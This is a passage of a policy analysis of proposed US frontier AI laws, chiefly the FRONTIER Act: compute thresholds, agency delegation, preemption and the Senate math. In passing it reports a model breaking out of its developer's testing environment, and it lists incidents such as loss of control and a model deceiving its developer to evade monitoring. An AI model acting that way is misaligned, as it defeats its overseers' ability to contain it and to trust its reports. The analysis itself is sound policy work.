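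People disagree about whether this is a success. Supporters say the law let companies host billions of people's posts without checking each one first. Critics say judges stretched it to cover choices that Congress never considered. In 1997, an appeals court held that the law protected a service even after someone had notified it of a defamatory post, and other courts followed. In 2023, the Supreme Court heard a case on whether the law covers videos that an algorithm recommends, but decided it without answering that question. A year later, an appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over a dangerous "challenge" video that the app had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting the challenge.

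So the law's text lasted, but judges did much of the updating. Whether that seems acceptable depends partly on whether one likes their decisions. Judges may also have to decide whether the law protects chatbot output. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't protect a chatbot's own output, because the company helps to create that output.

General wording also works better in a law that shields companies than in one that imposes duties. A company that misjudges Section 230 loses a lawsuit it might have lost anyway, while one that misjudges an undefined duty to test "dangerous" models could face penalties for breaking a rule it couldn't have understood. A court might also refuse to enforce such a rule. AI bills therefore have a good reason to use numbers, even though numbers go out of date.

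### How a fixed threshold ages

Several federal bills use the same threshold as SB 53 and Biden's reporting duty, 10^26 operations of training computation. But developers keep finding better data and training methods, so they need less computation to reach any given level of capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) gives a best guess that the computation needed falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

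Suppose Congress sets a permanent threshold of 10^26 operations on January 1, 2027, and a developer trains a model that day with exactly that much computation. The table shows the situation two years later.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Computation needed to match the 2027 model | Computation that a 10^26 model of 2029 would have needed with 2027 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
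| 10× | 10^24 | 10^28 |
| 50× | 4 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^29 |

At the middle rate, a developer could match the 2027 model with 1 percent of the threshold, so the law would not cover that developer. The training would take about 29 days on a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and would cost about $1.4 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. The law would also not cover a richer developer that stayed just under the threshold, even though it could train a model that would have needed 100 times the threshold in 2027.

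This example makes four assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that the rate stays constant, that it applies at this scale, that every developer has the best methods, and that two models with equal test scores are equally dangerous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain comes from a few methods that help most in very large training runs, so a developer with a small budget might gain less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model design, which together make about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. However, their largest runs were ten million times smaller than the threshold. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might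 Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on how quickly cheaper models match older ones.

The rate may also have risen recently. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict unseen text before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the error in those predictions has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs could explain some of the speedup, so it doesn't translate directly into an efficiency rate. The estimates still differ much more on how fast the threshold goes out of date than on whether it does.

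A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two public models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Many of those models will be ordinary by then. The law can therefore burden developers of ordinary models while missing models trained with less compute that are as capable as those Congress had in mind.

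How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. If Congress wants to watch the most capable models, a fixed threshold could work for years, because leading developers tend to keep using more training computation, though Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. If Congress wants every model that could help someone make a biological weapon to be tested, the threshold fails much sooner, because a model trained with less computation can be just as dangerous.

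Congress could choose a different measure, but the alternatives are unsettled, so it would be a bad time to write any single one permanently into law. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using prediction error on text as a basis for shared safety limits (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). His counterpart at Anthropic welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks that a full system would have to address (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). One problem is that the measure misses everything a model learns after its first stage of training. Another is that scores are hard to compare between companies, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

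### Letting an agency write the definition

Drafters have four main ways to keep a definition current.

| Method | What happens when the technology changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | An agency issues a new definition | The agency may lack staff, or may weaken the law |
| Automatic formula | The number changes on schedule | The formula may be wrong |
| Sunset | Congress must pass the law again | Opponents can block the renewal |
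| Mandatory review | Officials recommend a change | Nobody has to follow the recommendation |

Delegation is the most flexible approach, but a 2024 Supreme Court decision made the wording of a delegation more important. For forty years, the *Chevron* decision had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In the 2024 case, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

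Suppose a law requires tests of "advanced AI models" without defining the term. If an agency announced that the term covers every model above 10^24 operations, a developer could sue, and the judge would no longer have to defer to the agency. Congress could instead write "advanced AI models, as the secretary defines them by rule". The judge would then mostly ask whether the secretary had stayed within that power and given good reasons. The law professor Chafetz (2024) told a House committee that courts must still respect express delegations of this kind.

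Congress therefore has two sensible responses to *Loper Bright*, writing more specific statutes or delegating more explicitly, as Barczewski (2024) noted in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Legislative Drafter's Guide to Deference, Delegation, and Discretion after Loper Bright* prefers the first and advises drafters to make every major term as precise as they can, which would limit agencies' ability to claim powers Congress never meant to give them. But the email rule aged so badly because "180 days" was about as precise as a term can be. Congress has so far done little to adopt the second, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates*.

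The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte, would expressly allow a new Commerce Department official to raise the 10^26 threshold but not to lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower the threshold. In the worked example, the threshold would need to fall to 10^24 to keep covering models like the one from 2027, and the official would have to ask Congress to lower it. A power that can only shrink the law's coverage makes sense as reassurance for companies, and it would help with the growing number of ordinary models above the threshold, but not with capable models below it.

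Other limits on a delegation can have a similar effect. A version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fixed the threshold at 10^26 until 2027 and then let a new state office choose it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train to be covered. The bill would not have covered the $1.4 million model in the example, whatever threshold the office chose.

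An agency also needs staff and money to use its power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill authorizes no funding for the new official's office and gives it no special hiring powers, though it would have only 180 days to write its first rules. A hostile administration can also use a delegated power to leave a law with little effect, as the Treasury did when it exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Congress could guard against this by letting the agency extend the law's coverage freely but reduce it only after publishing evidence that the models it would exempt are safe. Companies would probably oppose that more strongly than any fixed number in the law.

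### Formulas, sunsets and reviews

An automatic formula updates a threshold without anyone having to make a decision. Companies planning a merger must notify the government if the deal is above a certain size, and in 2000 Congress tied that size to national output. By 2025 it had risen from $50 million to $126.4 million without another vote. This works because the government publishes a reliable figure for national output every year. It publishes nothing similar for AI efficiency, so Congress would have to guess in advance how fast efficiency will improve. If the formula lowered the threshold tenfold a year, then after two years the threshold would be 25 times too low if efficiency had only doubled each year, and 25 times too high if it had risen fiftyfold each year. The European Union's AI Act avoids this guess by letting the European Commission update its threshold of 10^25 operations,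 and it contains no automatic formula, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

A sunset clause creates a new chance to block the law at every renewal date, as happened with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing in time, a law has about a 51 percent chance of surviving three renewals. Shorter intervals keep the text more current, but they also make a lapse more likely because the law needs more renewals.

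Which part of a law expires affects who has to seek its renewal. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, would end its preemption of state laws after three years, while the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office lists no end date for the safety duties on developers. Companies that wanted preemption to continue would have to seek a new bill from Congress, and safety advocates could ask for an updated threshold in return. If the safety duties expired instead, companies could wait for them to end without seeking a bill.

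Mandatory review is the easiest of the four to enact because it doesn't commit anyone to changing the law. California's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year and may recommend changes, the National Law Review reported. The Great American AI Act would require similar federal recommendations from 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Reviews can at least put the problem on record, but Congress received a clear official statement in 2013 that the 180-day rule made no sense, and the rule is still law.

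The effect of a review depends on what happens if Congress does nothing. One federal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of advanced AI, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Passing a joint resolution is about as hard as passing a bill, so the provision adds very little to Congress's existing power to amend the law. Congress could instead let the new definition take effect unless a joint resolution rejected it. Opponents would then need 60 Senate votes for cloture, unless the law gave them a faster procedure.

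## The frontier AI bills facing the next Congress

Members of Congress have written several proposals to regulate frontier developers. Any introduced as bills will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them in the next few weeks. Sponsors of expired bills would have to reintroduce them and start the process again.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Sponsors publish discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft came within weeks of a new frontier safety bill in Illinois and Trump's Executive Order 14409.

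Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and submit to outside audits, and they could not retaliate against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would happen twice a year and cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Auditors would need a license, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) put the penalty for developers at $1 million per violation.

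The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The model has to cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The draft would also write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. Congress failed to do this in 2024, when the center had a different name.

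In exchange, states would lose, for three years, the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the affected laws include California's law on disclosing training data, which xAI is fighting in court, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

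Few were happy with this trade. The Washington Examiner found opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far, but said Congress should narrow the preemption and somewhat strengthen the federal powers before passing it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

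Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It kept and revised the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department. The House bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

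| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

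A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds. A developer that spent $5 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would have only the duties in the top row, even if it used a very dangerous model internally. The new Commerce official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

The yearly auditor would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted way to measure either, so two competent verifiers could disagree completely about the same model. A model expected to bring large medical advances could also pass despite a fairly high risk of catastrophe.

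Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed. The immunity would encourage people to enter a new and risky business. It would also remove a reason to be careful, leaving the threat of losing a license as the main check on a verifier that goes easy on its clients.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

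Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the Republican sponsors, connected the bill to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A reporting rule would not have prevented the breakout. In August another sponsor, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add language on containing models and to hold a markup in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

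Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one. A company that barely qualifies as very large averages about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, so a violation lasting a year could cost it more than a fifth of that. For Google's parent company, which took in roughly $400 billion in 2025, the same penalty would be less than 0.1 percent of revenue.

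The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

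The secretary's new power to issue these orders would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still try to restrict a model by citing another reason.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still pass laws on children's safety and on how businesses and state agencies use AI.

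The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers much less than the June draft's, but it has no end date, while the June draft's ended after three years. Safety advocates would therefore lose the bargaining power that a renewal would give them.

The word "new" may also cause disputes. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but a state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts aren't new. The sponsors could easily clarify the wording at a markup. If they don't, a judge may have to decide whether the bill displaces those state laws.

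Preemption would also start before most of the federal duties. Suppose the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Preemption begins, and developers must publish reports with new models |
| December 28, 2027 | Commerce must have a system for incident reports and rules for frameworks and verifiers |
| July 1, 2028 | Large developers must have frameworks, auditors and registrations |
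| One year after Commerce licenses the first available verifier | Very large developers must have hired a verifier |

If the sponsors' reading is right, California couldn't enforce its incident reporting rule after July 1, and the federal replacement might not exist for another six months. If Commerce took a month after finishing its rules to license the first verifier, developers would have until late January 2029 to hire one. So Congress could pass this law under Trump and not learn whether its most ambitious part works until the next president has taken office.

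The FRONTIER Act also drops the June draft's whistleblower protections, as *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out. Employees could report an incident to Commerce in confidence, but the bill wouldn't stop their employer from firing them for it. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas the bill preempts, but they wouldn't help an employee in Texas.

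In return for the loss of state rules, state attorneys general could sign up to receive federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to pause during the federal case. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore bring a weak case and settle it cheaply.

The federal floor that Trahan called for in November would remove most of these problems, but it would also make the bill much less appealing to companies and to Republicans who want one national rule.

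### The SAFE AI Act and the Senate bills

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy have outlined a separate House proposal, the SAFE AI Act. An outline helps sponsors seek support before they commit to exact wording, but a committee can't mark up the proposal until they introduce it as a bill. On September 16, Beyer and Trahan also led a bipartisan group urging House leaders to act immediately, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

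The main Senate bills take quite different approaches.

| Bill and lead sponsors | Duty | Who enforces it | Penalty | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Take part in federal testing of advanced models before release | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | No preemption |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Hawley) | Avoid defective design and warn users of dangers | Courts, in suits by victims and governments | Mainly damages | States can go further |

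Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have government staff run the testing program, while the FRONTIER Act would rely on verifiers hired by developers. This makes Hawley and Blumenthal's bill stricter in one important way. It gives companies no relief from state law, so they have little reason to help it pass. The AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic lead sponsor because Durbin is retiring.

John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill and Mark Warner's AI safety bill both failed in September when senators objected to passing them by unanimous consent. Steptoe's June list of federal AI bills also includes one against deceptive AI-generated election material, but that bill wouldn't regulate how frontier developers test their models.

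Senators have also tried to attach narrower AI proposals to the defense bill. Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks filed an amendment to the FY2027 NDAA on "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks". The text on GovInfo uses antitrust definitions from the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which suggests it would help AI companies share warnings with one another. The amendment put AI security in front of the people writing a must-pass bill, but the Senate only received it and didn't vote on it at the time.

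### The votes in 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Senator Hickenlooper's office released a letter on November 19 saying that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats" in the Senate, including newly won seats in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. Newsweek's count of Democratic senators in the leadership race, published four days later, also totals about 56.

| Vote | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
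|---|---|---|
| Senate cloture | 60 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 0 |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 | 11 |
| House passage under a special rule | 218 | 0 |
| House override of a veto | 290 | 290 minus the number of House Democrats |

If Democrats held 235 House seats, overriding a veto would take 55 House Republicans as well as the 11 in the Senate. That many Republicans are very unlikely to defy Trump over a standalone AI bill. The realistic way to pass one is to win the votes of four Republican senators and get Trump to sign.

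The four Republican votes needed for cloture may be hard to get. Hawley, Banks and Kennedy have each sponsored some kind of AI safety or security measure, but sponsoring one bill doesn't commit a senator to another, and Kennedy wanted companies, not the government, to control the kill switch. Some Democrats may also vote no. If six of them refused to weaken state law, supporters would need ten Republicans instead of four.

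### The FRONTIER Act, stage by stage

Most of what follows is a forecast, although the committees that received the bill in 2026 are a good guide.

**House committees.** In July the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and a reintroduced version would probably go to both again. Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren, who are in line to chair them, also co-chair the commission that rejected the June draft within hours. That doesn't mean they oppose the FRONTIER Act, which preempts much less, but Trahan will need support from both. The Science Committee also has its own AI security bill, which its *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* summarizes.

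Speaker-designate Hakeem Jeffries could bring the bill to the House floor under a special rule and pass it with Democratic votes alone. That would be quick, but a party-line vote would make it harder to win Republican votes in the Senate.

The Senate Commerce Committee would probably get the bill, because a Commerce Department official would run the new system. Maria Cantwell, its likely chair, wants a federal role in testing and may not be satisfied with private verifiers. If the Senate creates a select committee on AI with power to report bills, that could complicate the referral.

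**Senate floor.** Supporters would need floor time as well as the votes for cloture. Attaching their bill to a must-pass bill could save them that time. The most likely choice is the FY2028 NDAA, which Congress will probably finish in December 2027. Government funding bills are another possibility. The sponsors tried something similar in June, when they added a renewal of the 2015 cyber threat law, which many companies want, to the Great American AI Act.

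**The president.** Supporters would need Trump to accept the bill. If it were part of the NDAA, his staff could ask the negotiators to take it out, as they did with the GAIN AI Act.

### What Trump has said he would accept

The White House framework of March 2026 is still the most detailed statement of Trump's terms. It asked for broad preemption and no new federal body to write AI rules, and it came out before either of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals.

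The FRONTIER Act would preempt some of the state laws Trump objects to, but far fewer than he asked for. Its new under secretary would write AI rules but would sit within the existing Commerce Department, so the White House could choose whether to call the office a new body. Trump might also dislike the bill's limit on his power to restrict models.

Some signs are more favorable to the bill. Trump has already endorsed outside audits as a voluntary promise in the White House Accord. The FRONTIER Act also has no licensing system for models. Large developers would have to register before operating a model, but Commerce couldn't refuse a registration on the grounds that the model was too dangerous. It would have to use an emergency order instead.

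### Who supports a deal

**Both parties** are divided. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* shows that Republican sponsors present the FRONTIER Act mainly as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The party's outgoing Speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves. Some Democrats want much more than the bill offers. Hickenlooper asked the next majority leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction.

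**Frontier developers** generally prefer one national rule, but they disagree about how strict it should be. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have backed a political group that has more than $100 million and opposes strict state AI laws. Even developers that like the FRONTIER Act's audits may think preempting state law in three areas is too little in return for accepting them.

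Safety groups mostly prefer the July bill to the June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". He also thought passing it seemed like "a pretty heavy lift". A sponsor's office tends to collect friendly quotes, but even these include many requests for changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted states to keep their laws until the federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) takes a similar position. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft and then endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

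**Unions** joined the opposition to the June draft, even though it had a section on workers that included a provision on layoff notices. The FRONTIER Act dropped that section, so unions have less to gain from its passage, but they also have less to lose because its preemption is narrower.

**State officials** of both parties fought the broad moratoriums on state AI laws in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep most of their AI laws, so opposition may be softer outside the few states with frontier safety laws. California, New York and Illinois would give up the most, and together they elect many House Democrats.

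### A narrow law in 2027 or a stronger one later

Supporters of strict AI rules disagree about whether to take a deal like this or wait until at least January 2029 for a president who might sign something better. Smith (2026) predicts in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

The first argument for acting in 2027 is that AI is progressing quickly, so a law passed in 2030 may come too late to reduce the risks it targets. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Trahan's office quotes, also argued that outside evaluation would quickly build the ability to see what happens inside AI companies. Waiting is also risky because voters in 2028 could choose another president who opposes regulation, or take the Senate away from the Democrats. Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition" for his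 party, which gives Democrats a political reason to pass something and Republicans a reason not to help.

One argument for waiting concerns who would carry out the law. The commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge and decide when to issue emergency orders. Democrats plan to investigate the current secretary, Howard Lutnick. Hendrix and Jackson quote Jeffries accusing Lutnick and the department of "corrupt abuse of power" over Nvidia. It would be odd to give the department control of AI safety while taking power from the states. But the next administration would also inherit the law, and many of the law's duties wouldn't start until Trump's last year.

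A weak law could also make a stronger one harder to pass. In the earlier example of 100 senators ranked from strictest to loosest, suppose a president who favors strict rules takes office in 2029. If there is still no federal law, policy is at 100, and a bill to move it to 50 gets 74 votes. If Congress passed a narrow law at 65 in 2027, the same bill gets only 57 votes and fails cloture. The strictest bill that could pass would then be at about 56. The narrow law would have provided some protection from 2027, but the law that replaced it would be weaker than the one Congress could have passed without it.

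The example simplifies the Senate and leaves out state laws, but the basic worry is reasonable. The DEFIANCE Act may have stalled in the House partly because the TAKE IT DOWN Act had already passed.

The history of drug regulation supports both sides. Congress took 32 years to replace the weak law of 1906, but the department that enforced that law helped persuade Congress to require safety testing. A narrow AI law could likewise help bring about a stronger one if the Commerce Department hired good people and developers' reports gave them evidence of what was going wrong.

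The answer depends a lot on the preemption clause, which the sponsors can still change. They could delay preemption in each area until the federal duty in that area takes effect, as the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute suggested, and restore the three-year limit from the June draft. States would then lose less if the Commerce Department did its job badly, and companies would have to return to Congress around 2030 to keep their national rule.
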